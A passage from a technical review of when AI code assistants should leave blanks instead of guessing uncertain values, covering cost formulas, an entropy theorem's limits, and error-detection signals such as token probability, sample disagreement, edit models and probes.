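| Four discounts (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.40 | 1.28 | 3 s | 3 s | Equal |
| One at 0.5, and 1,000 sharing the rest | 0.50 | 4.15 | 2.5 s | 3 s | Guess |

The last row is a clear counterexample to the theorem. Its entropy is more than four times H*, but the guess is right half the time and costs less than the blank. A setting with one usual default and a great many rare alternatives could have this distribution. Even the discount contradicts the theorem, because its entropy is above H* but the two costs are equal.

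A placeholder is guaranteed to be the better choice only at a far higher entropy. This threshold follows from Fano's bound, which *Bayesian Error Based Sequences of Mutual Information Bounds* (2014) gives in an explicit form. With M candidates and an error rate of e, entropy cannot exceed h(e) + e × ln(M − 1), where h(e) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities e and 1 − e. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an error rate of 0.6, the break-even point for the example costs, the limit is 0.67 + 6.91, or about 7.58 nats. This is as uncertain as a choice between almost 2,000 equally likely tokens. Above that limit, the best guess must be wrong more than 60% of the time, so the placeholder is better. Between 0.92 and 7.58 nats, entropy alone is not enough to determine which is better.

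Zhu and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They call their formula a worst-case bound, say that real token distributions are far from uniform, and use the theorem to motivate training a model, not as a rule for running one. But a uniform distribution is the worst case for the guess, and therefore the best case for the placeholder, because it makes the top probability as low as it can be for a given entropy. The bound therefore cannot guarantee that a placeholder is better than a guess for other distributions. Later in the paper, they still cite the theorem as a guarantee for high-entropy positions. In their experiments, neither a fixed cut-off for entropy nor one for top probability reduced editing cost.

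The probability rule itself does not depend on the theorem. Its weaknesses are in what it counts as a cost.

### Checking time and missed errors

The basic rule assumes that a right guess takes the developer no effort, but a developer who sees `discount = 0.90` has to check the figure before knowing it is right. The rule also assumes that the developer notices and corrects every wrong guess. Both assumptions make guessing seem to save more effort than it does.

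Let v be the time needed to check a guess, m the share of wrong guesses that the developer misses, and L the eventual cost of a missed one. C_HC now covers only the repair after the developer has noticed the error. The average cost of a guess becomes

v + (1 − p) × [(1 − m) × C_HC + m × L]

and the placeholder is cheaper when

p < 1 − (C_PC − v) / [(1 − m) × C_HC + m × L].

| Illustrative assumptions | Average cost of a wrong guess, after checking | Leave a blank below |
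|---|---|---|
| No checking time, no missed errors | 5 s | 0.40 |
| 0.5 s to check every guess | 5 s | 0.50 |
| The same, and 5% of errors missed at 60 s each | 7.75 s | 0.68 |
| The same, and 1% of errors missed at 600 s each | 10.95 s | 0.77 |
| The same, and 5% of errors missed at 600 s each | 34.75 s | 0.93 |

Half a second of checking raises the threshold from 0.40 to 0.50. If the original 5 seconds included noticing the error, the threshold would be 0.44, because checking would add time only to right guesses. Missed errors have a much larger effect. In the last row, they account for 30 of the 34.75 seconds, although the developer catches 95% of the mistakes.

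Ten minutes is a reasonable estimate of the time lost to an incorrect discount that reaches customers, but developers usually discover an invented function name when they run the program. An assistant that is 80% sure of both should therefore write the function name and leave the discount blank. A single confidence threshold can't do this, because the right threshold depends on how an error would be discovered.

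A threshold of 0.93 would also be frustrating to use. At 90% confidence, nine out of ten blanks would replace a correct guess. The developer would spend an extra 2.5 seconds on each blank and never see the occasional ten-minute mistake that the blanks prevented. The assistant could therefore seem needlessly cautious even if the calculation were right.

The share of errors that developers miss is uncertain. In the Java experiment by Tang and colleagues, even the participants who knew that Copilot had written the code left over 40% of its bugs unfixed. Putting 40% into the formula would raise the threshold to 0.99. But those participants were reviewing whole programs, so the figure may not apply to a developer checking one number in a line they were about to type themselves.

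Checking times are also hard to carry over. *Reading Between the Lines* reports that when programmers stopped to think about a Copilot suggestion before accepting it, they took 3.96 seconds on average, or 7.03 including any later checking. When they accepted a suggestion and put off thinking about it, the median time was 6.48 seconds and the mean 15.21. All of these are longer than the 3 seconds allowed for filling a blank. Using any of them as v would push the threshold above 1, so the assistant would have to leave a blank even when it was certain.

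This absurd result comes from counting the time for a whole suggestion as the time for one value. A developer still has to read a suggestion that contains a blank, so the formula should include only the extra time spent checking the value that the blank would replace. The timings do not measure that separately.

Developers can also fill a blank incorrectly, such as by entering `0.15` for 15% off. Suppose this happens 2% of the time, both when they fill blanks and when they retype a wrong guess, and each error takes up the same 600 seconds. Errors then add an average of 12 seconds to every manual entry. Under the assumptions in the table's last row, the threshold falls from 0.93 to about 0.69. Counting missed errors only for guesses would exaggerate the case for placeholders.

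### Values that span several tokens

The rule applies to one token at a time, but a developer corrects or fills in a whole value. The address `/start_approval` from Zhu and colleagues' web application probably takes several tokens. If an address has three tokens and the assistant gives each a 0.8 probability of being right, given that the earlier ones are right, the whole address is right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

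Adding a fourth such token reduces the probability that the whole address is correct to 0.41. With half a second of checking time, the threshold is 0.50. Each token is well above that on its own, so a rule that judges tokens separately would write the address. But guessing the address takes the developer about 3.5 seconds on average, compared with 3 for a single blank, because the guess is wrong 59% of the time.

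Adding up time token by token also miscounts repairs. An address with three wrong tokens would count as three corrections of 5 seconds each, though the developer would probably select the whole address and replace it once. Three neighbouring placeholders would likewise count as three blanks when one would do. A fair comparison sets one guess for the entire value against one blank.

Later tokens can look safer than they are. After writing `/start`, the assistant might give `_approval` a very high probability because that is a natural way to finish. If the developer wanted `/applications`, the high probability only means that the two halves of the wrong address fit together. The entropy theorem avoids this problem by assuming that all the earlier tokens are correct, but a working assistant has to continue from whatever it has already written.

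The assistant also needs a rule for where the blank begins. If it splits `0.90` into `0`, `.` and `90`, its confidence may be high for the first two tokens and low only for the last. A rule that blanks only low-confidence tokens would then produce `discount = 0.[blank]`. This saves two keystrokes if the developer wants 0.85, but they have to delete the `0.` if they want a named constant such as `MEMBER_RATE`.

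*R-U-SURE?* (Johnson, Tarlow and Walder, 2023) describes a system that generates several possible completions and treats each as something the developer might want. It takes one as the suggestion, compares it with the others rather than judging its tokens in isolation, and searches for the set of uncertainty markings that would be most useful on average across all of them. In one version, it highlights doubtful code instead of removing it.

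One scoring example gives an unmarked token 1 point if it is correct and kept, and −1 if it is wrong and deleted. A marked token earns 0.7 if right and loses 0.3 if wrong, because a developer who double-checks it saves less time but also finds mistakes more easily. An empty suggestion scores 0.

For a single token that is right with probability p, an unmarked guess scores 2p − 1 on average and a highlighted guess scores p − 0.3. The unmarked guess is therefore best when p is above 0.7, the highlighted guess between 0.3 and 0.7, and a blank below 0.3. These cut-offs only illustrate the approach, because Johnson and colleagues used a more elaborate scoring function in their experiments. Zhu and colleagues' rule doesn't include highlighting; it compares a blank only with an unmarked guess. With the scores above, the assistant would show `0.90` and highlight it.

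### Near misses

The rule depends on the premise that filling a blank takes less effort than correcting an error. If the two take the same effort, the threshold is zero and the assistant should always guess. Zhu and colleagues assume this premise in their mathematics, though in their lay summary they describe it as something they taught the AI about human effort.

A wrong guess that is nearly right, such as `0.86` for `0.85`, can take less time to fix than a blank takes to fill. If changing the one digit takes 2 seconds and filling a blank takes 3, the guess saves the developer a second even when it is certain to be wrong.

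Real errors would be a mixture. Suppose some wrong guesses take 2 seconds to correct and the rest take 5. If 30% are near misses, the average correction takes 4.1 seconds and the threshold falls from 0.40 to 0.27. At 50%, it falls to 0.14. Once two thirds of wrong guesses are near misses, the average correction takes 3 seconds and a placeholder never wins. (These figures leave out checking time and missed errors.)

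*SAGA* (2023) provides some evidence on how common such errors are. It tested a model that writes assert statements, the lines in a software test that specify the expected result. On one dataset, 30.7% of the model's incorrect statements differed from the developer's version by one token, and 53.8% by at most three. On another, the figures were 10.5% and 26.7%. The share therefore varies greatly with the code, and newer models may make different mistakes.

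However, fixing a one-token error can still mean replacing most of a number, as with `0.90` and `0.85`, which may differ by a single token. Placeholders also fit best where only one or two tokens are wrong, because the rest of the line is already right. The *SAGA* figures therefore support leaving small blanks about as much as they support the objection to it.

Counting characters is no more reliable. *Coeditor* (2023), a paper on a tool for predicting code edits, notes that the standard count of changed characters ignores cursor movement, underestimates substitutions and overestimates large deletions. A developer can delete a wrong 40-character argument list with one selection, but may need several keystrokes just to reach a single wrong digit in the middle of it.

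Programmers do value code that is nearly right. In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* (Dibia, Fourney and colleagues, 2022), experienced programmers saw short Python functions from five models next to correct solutions. Of the functions that failed their tests, the 46 programmers in the analysis rated 42% as at least "somewhat useful". Their usefulness ratings closely matched their estimates of how easy the code would be to fix (a correlation of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match). One function needed only a short added call to take the absolute value of a number.

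The 42% probably overstates how often this happens in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately included many functions that failed their tests but closely resembled the correct solution, and participants could compare each function with a working version to help find the fault. Participants also judged only whether wrong code was better than starting without it, and a version with a blank in the faulty place might have been just as useful.

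### When the developer does not know the answer

The 3-second estimate for filling a blank holds only if the developer already knows what to type. The person writing the checkout code may not have been in the meeting where someone chose the discount. They might have to search old messages or ask a colleague, which would take much longer than typing the value.

This does not automatically favour guessing, because a developer who notices a wrong guess also has to find the right answer. What matters is whether a guess can save the developer from looking it up. Suppose looking up the discount takes 60 seconds, and a missed error again costs 600. Ignoring the small amount of time spent reading the figure, there are four cases:

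| What the developer does | Right guess | Wrong guess | Blank | Leave a blank below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the figure | 0 s | 5 s | 3 s | 0.40 |
| Recognises the right figure on sight, but would otherwise look it up | 0 s | 65 s | 63 s | 0.03 |
| Looks it up whatever the assistant writes | 60 s | 65 s | 63 s | 0.40 |
| Looks it up for a blank, but accepts any guess | 0 s | 600 s | 63 s | 0.90 |

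Many developers cannot recall the exact name of a library function but would recognise it immediately, so a guess is very useful to them. An assistant that is right only 10% of the time would still save them effort on average, provided they recognise the right name and reject the others.

If the developer looks up the answer regardless, the 60 seconds appear in every column and cancel out, so the threshold returns to 0.40. The last developer benefits most from a blank, because it makes them look up information they would otherwise have done without. Depending on what they know and how careful they are, two people with the same line of code and the same assistant can therefore need different responses, one a blank and the other a guess.

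Looking something up can also take much longer than a minute. For *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams*, Ko, DeLine and Venolia (2007) observed 17 developers at Microsoft in 90-minute sessions and recorded what information the developers wanted, where they looked and what stopped them from finding it. The hardest questions to answer were about design, such as the intention behind existing code or code not yet written. Developers often had to put off a task because the only people who knew the answer were unavailable.

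Search times in that study also varied widely. In a table for the same research in Venolia (2010), *The Next IDE*, the longest search for what coworkers had been doing lasted 11 times as long as the average, and the longest search for the code that caused a particular program state lasted more than ten times the average. A single value for C_PC doesn't capture this variation, and an assistant has little basis for predicting whether a blank will take three seconds to fill or end the developer's work on that function for the day.

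Search tools have improved since 2007, and an assistant can now do some of the searching itself, but searching only finds answers that somebody has written down.

### The reply from Zhu and colleagues

Zhu and colleagues anticipate the near-miss objection. They say their framework is meant for high-entropy positions, where they argue that errors are usually invented details or faulty logic rather than small slips. They add that correction is even harder because checking and rejecting a misleading suggestion takes mental effort, and the suggestion can anchor the developer's thinking.

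The argument about entropy is weak, because entropy does not measure how different the alternatives are. If the discount were equally likely to be any of the hundred values from 0.00 to 0.99, the entropy would be about 4.6 nats, five times H*, but a developer could still correct any wrong guess by changing at most two digits.

The paper's own examples have the same feature. The paper opens with a loop that runs up to 3, although the assistant could not know the right limit. Entropy is high there, but replacing a single digit is about as easy as an edit can be. Another example is a discount for VIP customers, where, according to a comment in the code, a guess of 0.8 would force users to "mentally verify and reject" it. The effort there is in checking the value, since deleting `0.8` takes almost no time.

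The argument about mental effort is therefore the stronger half of the reply, and some evidence now supports it. Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, watched 14 developers work on their own projects with AI assistants, mostly through chat. They labelled 76 of the actions involving AI as fixation, which means sticking to an initial assumption after the evidence has changed. The developers later undid or discarded 33 of these (43%), compared with about 29% of all their actions involving AI.

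In one session, a developer copied ChatGPT's code for reading a file and got an error. She blamed the programming environment and kept duplicating the same block of code before she realised that the file path was wrong. An assistant cannot know a file path on someone else's computer. A blank in place of the path would have shown her immediately where to make the correction, which takes a few seconds.

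The study is small, and the researchers judged for themselves which actions were biased. Their category also includes sticking with a plan because of effort already spent on it, so the 43% does not measure anchoring on a suggested value. No participant received a blank for comparison. Still, the episode makes it plausible that a trivial edit can take a lot of effort when the developer has misunderstood the problem.

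Zhu and colleagues also estimate from usage logs that filling in a placeholder takes 0.62 to 0.68 times as much effort as correcting a wrong guess, which would put the basic threshold between 0.32 and 0.38. Even if that average is right, the premise may not hold for a particular value.

Under the extended formula, a blank can save time even when correcting a wrong guess is always quicker than filling a blank. Suppose every wrong guess is a near miss that takes 2 seconds to correct. The basic rule would then never leave a blank. Suppose also that checking takes half a second, and that developers miss 5% of the errors and lose 600 seconds to each one they miss. A wrong guess then takes an average of 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 600 = 31.9 seconds on top of the check, and the threshold is 0.92, almost the same as when a correction took 5 seconds.

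Near misses may also be the errors developers are most likely to overlook, since `0.86` looks more like `0.85` than `0.20` does. A discount that is one percentage point off is quick to fix, but that only helps if somebody notices the error. The objection is therefore strongest for mistakes that show up at once, such as a misspelled variable name that the editor underlines.

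## Finding the parts of a suggestion that are likely to be wrong

An assistant needs some signal that the number in `discount = 0.90` is doubtful, and that the rest of the line is not, to leave a blank for only the number. Researchers have tried several signals, and each one misses some errors and flags some correct code.

| Signal | What it measures | An error it can miss | Correct code it can flag |
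|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability or entropy | How predictable a token was from the text before it | An invented function with a natural name | A new variable name |
| Disagreement among samples | How much several suggestions for the same place differ | A mistake that every sample repeats | Code with several equally good versions |
| Edit model | How often developers changed such code | An error that developers rarely notice | Code that people change for style |
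| Probe, or the model's own rating | Patterns that resemble known errors | An error unlike the known ones | Unusual but correct code |
| Compiler, test or project search | Whether the code breaks a rule that software can check | A valid but wrong value | A call to a function the developer has yet to write |

Most tokens in a suggestion are right, so a useful signal must rarely flag correct ones. With the earlier timings, a blank saves 2 seconds if it replaces a wrong guess and wastes 3 if it replaces a right one, so at least 60% of the blanks must replace wrong guesses to avoid a net loss of time. Suppose 5 tokens out of 100 are wrong, and a signal flags three of them along with 10 of the 95 correct ones. It classifies 88 of the 100 tokens correctly, but the 13 blanks would save 6 seconds and waste 30.

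### Token probability and entropy

Using low token probability as a sign of error takes almost no extra computation, because the model calculates the probabilities anyway, but correct code can also score low. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of naming a new variable. Many names would do, so each gets only a small share of the probability, and the one the model picks looks doubtful although nothing is wrong with it. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that a correct token can also have a low probability because its syntax or formatting is rare in the training data.

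Missing an invented function is more harmful than flagging a harmless variable name. In a shop's code, `get_member_discount` is a natural name for a function, so a model could give it a high probability whether or not the project contains it. Entropy is calculated from the same probabilities, so it has the same weakness and is high for the harmless variable name but low for the invented function.

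### An experiment with two kinds of highlighting

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether seeing the doubtful tokens helps programmers. Thirty employees of a large US technology company each did three short Python tasks, starting from code that OpenAI's Codex model had written in 2022. Each person did one task without highlights, one with the least probable tokens highlighted, and one with highlights on the tokens that an edit model predicted a programmer would change. The researchers randomised the order of the tasks and the type of highlighting for each, and limited each task to 10 minutes.

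To build the edit model, the researchers had asked nine other employees to correct the same Codex output, with six people working on each task. The model highlighted any token that at least four of the six had changed. For the other method, the researchers highlighted tokens with a probability below 0.694, a cut-off that gave almost the same amount of highlighted text (205 characters, compared with 203).

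The two methods marked very different things. One task was to write a number in base 7, and Codex's main mistake was to add an extra `0` to every answer. The edit model highlighted only that `0`, while the low-probability highlights fell on correct words such as `class`, `if` and `return`. In another task, Codex essentially wrote in a different programming language, Ruby. The low-probability highlights missed one of the most obvious errors, the keyword `end`, probably because `end` is easy to predict once a program has started in Ruby. In the third task, the low-probability highlights marked one of the two errors.

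| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time per task | 9.28 min | 9.58 min | 8.61 min |
| Stopped by the time limit | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Rating of the highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Programmers were about a minute faster with the edit model's highlights than with the low-probability highlights (p = 0.003). They were 40 seconds faster than with no highlights, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.066). The benefit is probably larger than measured, because the time limit cut off more people in the two slower conditions. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant (p = 0.145), and many low scores came from people who ran out of time. In two of the three tasks, everyone who finished early passed all the tests.

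The edit model's highlights also affected what programmers changed. They kept 35.3% of the tokens it highlighted, compared with 53.5% of the tokens it would have marked when no highlights were shown. Highlighting low-probability tokens made little difference, as programmers kept 73.9% of them with highlights and 76.8% without.

These figures also suggest how well blanks would have worked in the same places. Without highlighting, programmers changed only about 23% of the low-probability tokens, barely more than the 21% of all tokens they changed. If blanks had replaced those low-probability tokens, more than three quarters would have removed code that the programmers kept. Even the edit model's tokens needed changing only 46.5% of the time, below the 60% in the example above. But many programmers ran out of time before fixing everything, so the true share of wrong tokens was probably higher.

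Neither method could highlight code that was missing. The base 7 program also failed on one special case that the tests did not cover, and eight of the 30 programmers, spread fairly evenly across the three conditions, submitted it with that fault. Several participants said that when code wasn't highlighted, they took that as a sign it was right. Blanks could have the same effect, since a developer who fills one in may assume that the assistant was sure of everything else.

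### Predicting edits from logs

The edit model in the experiment used corrections people had already made to the exact code it was evaluating, so it shows what a very good signal could do. A coding assistant would need a general model that predicts edits to new code. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training one on the logs that companies such as GitHub already collect, which record each suggestion and what the developer did with it.

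They point out two problems with such data. When developers change working code for style, such as by renaming a variable, the change looks like a correction in the log. Developers also leave errors in place when they don't notice them. If most developers accept a wrong discount and never return to it, `0.90` will look like a good suggestion in the log. An edit model is therefore weakest on silent errors, where a placeholder could save the most time. Records of later bug fixes might fill part of this gap, but a fix made months later would be difficult to trace back to one accepted suggestion.

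### Why a fixed cut-off did not save effort

Zhu and colleagues tried the simplest way of turning uncertainty into placeholders. They had ordinary Qwen2.5-Coder models, which were not trained to leave blanks, complete code from a test set of 523 examples. Annotators had confirmed that each example needed at least one placeholder. The researchers then replaced every token whose entropy was above a cut-off with a placeholder, trying a range of cut-offs. They did the same for tokens whose top probability was too low. They estimated the editing effort as 1 minus the edit similarity between the result and the developer's final code.

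No cut-off saved effort overall for any size of model. Relaxing the cut-off produced fewer blanks, so the effort required settled close to that of the original suggestions. The researchers attribute the failure of intermediate cut-offs to badly placed blanks cancelling out the gains from good ones. Saving effort would be harder still in ordinary use, where many suggestions need no blank.

The test may have made cut-offs look worse than they are, partly because the researchers inserted the blanks after the model had finished writing. The rest of the suggestion therefore still followed from the hidden guess. If the model wrote `settings.get("discount")` and only `settings` was below the cut-off, the developer would get `[blank].get("discount")`. A developer who wanted a number there would have to delete `.get("discount")` as well as fill in the blank.

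Second, the measure can penalise a well-placed blank. The line `discount = 0.90` has a similarity of 0.87 to the correct line. A placeholder counts as one character, so `discount = [blank]` has a similarity of only 22/27, or about 0.81. The measure therefore ranks the wrong discount above the blank, because it shares the characters `0.` with the right one. The measure also leaves out checking time and missed errors. The experiment is good evidence that a fixed cut-off does not reduce the number of characters to edit, but weaker evidence about total effort.

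On the same test set, the places that needed a blank had higher average entropy than the rest of the code. Zhu and colleagues treat this as support for their theory, but the difference is partly a result of their choosing places where a model's suggestion had differed from what the developer wrote. The entropy values of the two groups could also overlap heavily despite the different averages. If many correct tokens have high entropy too, no single cut-off will separate them from the errors.

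### Recalibrating the probabilities

If a model's confidence is too high or too low, the assistant's developers can correct it using examples whose answers they know. The usual method, Platt scaling, fits a simple curve that converts the model's confidence into the observed success rate. For example, if guesses with a confidence of 0.8 are right only half the time, the curve changes 0.8 to about 0.5.

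Scaling makes the confidence scores more meaningful but normally leaves their order unchanged. If the model was more confident in the invented function than in the new variable name, it will still be more confident in it after scaling. Trying every possible cut-off therefore already covers any correction of this kind, and a single scaling curve for all tokens could not have made the fixed cut-offs that Zhu and colleagues tested work.

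A correction that varies with context could do better. Lin and colleagues grouped similar pieces of code and fitted a separate correction curve to each group. They tested 14 open models on fixing bugs, repairing security flaws and revising code after a reviewer's comment. The separate curves gave better calibration than a single curve, most clearly when revising code after a comment. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families and are no longer current.

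Their study also compared ways of combining token probabilities into one score for a whole revision, and using the lowest probability worked best. If a 20-token suggestion has 19 tokens at 0.99 and one, a discount, at 0.4, the average is still 0.96, while the minimum is 0.4. The researchers also tried giving less weight to tokens with little influence on the code that followed, so that harmless variations would matter less, but the plain minimum still did better. The study tested these scores as estimates of whether a whole revision is right, and did not test whether the least likely token is the wrong one.

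The cut-off needs to be recalibrated when the model changes. In *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful*, Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues (2025) measured perplexity, which is higher when text is harder for a model to predict, on 2,254 files from 881 GitHub projects. Perplexity depended on the model, although the ranking of languages under any one model was largely stable. A cut-off chosen for one model may therefore lead to far too many blanks with another, and a project in two languages may need two cut-offs.

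What the score is calibrated to predict also matters. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) notes that most earlier work tested confidence on general tasks or on whether code functions correctly, not on whether it is secure. A model could be well calibrated about whether code will pass tests and still be overconfident that the code is secure.

### Disagreement among sampled completions

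Another approach is to have the model complete the same code several times and see which parts change. R-U-SURE, the system by Johnson and colleagues described earlier, does this with 31 samples. It takes the most probable one as the suggestion, then marks the uncertain parts in the way that gives the highest average score over all 31 possible intentions. Three samples are enough to show how this works:

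```python
discount = settings.get("discount")
discount = 0.90
discount = 0.85
```

Suppose the first is the suggestion, which has five tokens: `discount`, `=`, `settings`, `.get` and `("discount")`. As before, an unmarked token scores 1 if the developer keeps it and −1 if they delete it, while a marked token scores 0.7 if kept and −0.3 if deleted. This simple version subtracts nothing when the developer has to add missing code.

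| Marked as uncertain | Developer wants the first line | Wants `0.90` | Wants `0.85` | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 1.00 |
| `settings` | 4.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 1.37 |
| `settings.get("discount")` | 4.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.10 |
| The whole line | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.50 |

The best choice is to mark everything after the equals sign. A cut-off based on token probability might mark only `settings`, because `.get` is very likely to follow `settings`. Johnson and colleagues found this problem in a function a model generated for converting binary numbers. The model gave a division sign a low probability and the `10` after it a high one, though the `10` made sense only if the division was right.

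Removing the uncertain part would score 2.00, so highlighting it is only slightly better. If a fourth sample contained yet another figure, the average for highlighting would fall to 1.85, and removing the uncertain part would be better.

A long suggestion has too many possible combinations of uncertain regions to check each one. The full system solves a separate problem for each sample and adjusts the solutions until they agree, or uses an approximate answer if they don't. It also aligns the uncertain regions with the structure of the code and adds a penalty for each separate place that needs an edit, so it tends to mark one complete expression instead of scattered tokens.

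The researchers tested R-U-SURE on 45,000 completions in Java, JavaScript, C++ and Python, using a model with 5 billion parameters. They compared the tokens R-U-SURE marked with the changes needed to turn each completion into the original code. R-U-SURE had an F1 score of 72.1, while three cut-offs for token probability scored between 61.4 and 64.4. F1 combines the share of marked tokens that needed changing with the share of necessary changes that the system marked, and a perfect score is 100.

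R-U-SURE's advantage in estimated usefulness was much less clear. It scored 84.4, while marking as much of the code as the rules allowed scored 81.8. The scoring rule evidently gave too small a penalty for excessive warnings, which a developer would soon ignore. The test also used the existing text of a file in place of a developer, so nobody had seen or edited the suggestions.

R-U-SURE took between one second and one minute to combine the samples. Eight samples of eight lines each took up to about 1.5 seconds, and 32 longer samples could take more than 40 seconds. That is too slow for suggestions that appear as someone types, though the authors designed the code for flexibility rather than speed. R-U-SURE also reports training a model to imitate the results in real time with comparable accuracy.

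A more basic limit is that sampling can't reveal a wrong figure that appears in all 31 samples, because there is no disagreement to find. In one of the paper's examples, the system highlighted most of the incorrect code but missed changes needed elsewhere. Samples can also differ harmlessly, for instance when one uses a loop and another does the same work in a single expression. In a text comparison, this difference looks like uncertainty about what the developer wants.

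### The signals compared on the same code

Gros and Devanbu made the most useful direct comparison. They had GPT-4o, which is now several generations old, write functions for four collections of programming problems. When a function failed its tests, they used stronger models to search for the smallest repair that would make it pass. In one case, the only mistake was a `>=` sign. They counted the tokens that the repair changed as errors, so they could test each signal token by token.

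The main measure was the Brier skill score. A score of 0 means a signal is no better than giving every token the average chance of being right, and 1 is perfect. The table shows the scores after Platt scaling, for all the problems together and for the collection from real GitHub projects.

| Signal | All problems | Real projects |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Agreement with five more samples | 0.13 | 0.17 |
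| GPT-4o's own rating of each line | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Probe using a model with 0.5 billion parameters | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Probe using a model with 7 billion parameters | 0.17 | 0.02 |

Token probability was almost useless for finding the errors. Scaling brought its calibration error close to zero, but only because nearly every token ended up with the same confidence, close to the overall share of tokens that were correct.

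A probe is a small classifier that learns to recognise errors from a model's internal activity. Probes did best when their training data included similar problems. The right-hand column shows results for probes trained only on the other collections, which lost most of their advantage. A company with its own edit logs could train a probe on more relevant code, but would need labels for individual tokens.

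On real projects, comparing samples worked much better than any other method. It was also far simpler than R-U-SURE. A token that appeared in three of the five extra samples got a confidence of 3/5, which the researchers then rescaled. A skill score of 0.17 still leaves most of the uncertainty unexplained, and nobody has shown that it would be enough to place blanks where they save developers effort.

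The signals also differ in speed. An assistant can generate the five samples in parallel if it has enough computing power. A probe adds little delay when it uses the internal activity of the model that wrote the code. Asking GPT-4o to rate its own lines added an average of 432 tokens, whereas Tencent's ordinary completions average about 11. The time needed to generate those extra tokens may be acceptable when a coding agent writes a long function, but not when an assistant completes a line at the cursor.

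Newer methods also use the model's internal activity, but some don't locate errors precisely enough to show where a placeholder should go. *CoHalLo* (2025) trains a detector on hand-labelled code and uses the detector's internal activity to find the lines responsible for its prediction. Flagging the whole line `discount = 0.90` would not show which part to leave blank.

### Compilers, tests and project searches

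A compiler or a search of the project can catch mistakes even when the model is confident in them. If an assistant writes `get_member_discount()` and no such function exists, a search will show that it is missing. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gives the example of a program that imports `torchtext.secure_tokenizers`, a module that does not exist. Debugging can't make that import work, so someone has to replace it.

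These checks are less helpful with code that is valid but wrong. *CodeTD* (2026) reports that about 78% of the incorrect programs in its analysis had logical errors, meaning they did not do what the prompt asked. It concludes that tools that analyse code without running it are of little help. Tests can catch some of the remaining errors, but they may be unavailable, incomplete, expensive or unsafe to run. *Refusing the Impossible* also warns that generated code may contain a plausible but wrong constant that tests do not detect, and the discount is an error of this kind.

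*A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao et al., 2025) lists private codebases as a remaining challenge for detecting hallucinations. An assistant inside the editor has an advantage because it can search the developer's files, even if no public model has seen them. But unfinished code produces false alarms, because a missing function may be one the developer plans to write next rather than one the model invented.

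Checks and samples therefore catch different mistakes. A project search can reject an invented function even if it appears in every sample. Sampling can reveal a doubtful number that compiles without error, such as when the samples vary between `0.90`, `0.80` and `0.85`. If every sample contains `0.90` and that value is wrong, neither method will find the error.

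## Training and building systems that write code with placeholders

If an assistant blanks out doubtful tokens after the model has finished writing, the remaining code can still depend on the removed guess, as in `[blank].get("discount")`. A system can avoid this by deciding where to leave blanks as it writes, or by removing whole units of code afterwards. Researchers have built both kinds of system.

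| System | How a blank arises | What building it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Grammformer (2021) | The model leaves one branch of the program's structure unfinished | Ordinary public code and a parser, which works out the structure of code |
| Partial programs with a guarantee (2023) | An optimiser removes uncertain branches from a finished program | A code model, a parser and examples with known answers |
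| APC (2026) | The model writes a placeholder like any other token | Logs of suggestions and developers' final code |

### Placeholders that ordinary models already write

Code models sometimes leave placeholders for a person to fill in, even without special training to do so. Public code includes course exercises and unfinished projects, where the body of a function may be just `# Your code here`. Zhang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Solution or Skeleton?*, gave 24 open models the names and descriptions of 164 short Python functions and let them continue the code. Of the 21 models they could compare directly, 11 began at least 10% of their answers with a placeholder comment.

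The surrounding file had a very large effect on whether models left code unfinished. When the function above the task was unfinished, 20 of the 24 models left the new one unfinished at least 96% of the time, and they almost always copied the exact form of the placeholder. When the function above was finished, all but one left the new one unfinished less than 8% of the time. Changing a single word in a file path, such as `solution` to `starter`, raised the rate by a median of about 17 percentage points. In the three models the researchers examined for this, the ability to solve a task explained only 8% to 15% of the variation in how strongly the model leaned towards a placeholder.

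These placeholders are therefore a poor sign that information is missing, and they stand for a whole function body rather than one value. An assistant should use a marker that never occurs in real files, such as the reserved character APC uses, because a model will copy `# TODO` from the code around it. Even then, a blank that the developer leaves unfilled might lead the assistant to produce more of them in later suggestions. This is a guess based on the copying results, but it would be easy to test.

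In *Learning to Complete Code with Sketches*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2021) considered having a standard model output a hole whenever it was uncertain. They rejected the idea because the model had never seen code with holes in it and could not sensibly continue past one.

### Grammformer: choosing what to leave unfinished

Grammformer writes code by filling in a syntax tree, which represents a program as units that contain smaller units. An assignment, for example, contains a name and an expression, which may contain further expressions. Grammformer starts with one unfinished unit and repeats two steps. First, a selector can pick any unfinished unit in the code so far, or end the process. An expander then writes the contents of the chosen unit, which may include new unfinished units. When the selector ends the process, the software turns all remaining unfinished units into holes.

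This is a shortened version of an example in the paper:

```
r = <Expr>
r = <Expr> * <ParenthesizedExpr>
r = <Expr> * (<Expr> - <Identifier>(<ArgList>))
r = <Expr> * (<Expr> - foo(args))
r = x * (<Expr> - foo(args))
r = x * ([blank] - foo(args))
```

Grammformer writes the function call on the right before it fills in `x`, and it never expands the term in the middle. Because it makes no hidden guess for that term, nothing else in the line depends on one. In the running example, the selector could stop at `discount = <Expr>`.

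Each hole also covers a complete unit of code. Guo and colleagues had tried adding a hole token to a model that writes from left to right, but the model produced fragments such as `szconv.[blank])`, where the developer would have to supply the missing opening parenthesis.

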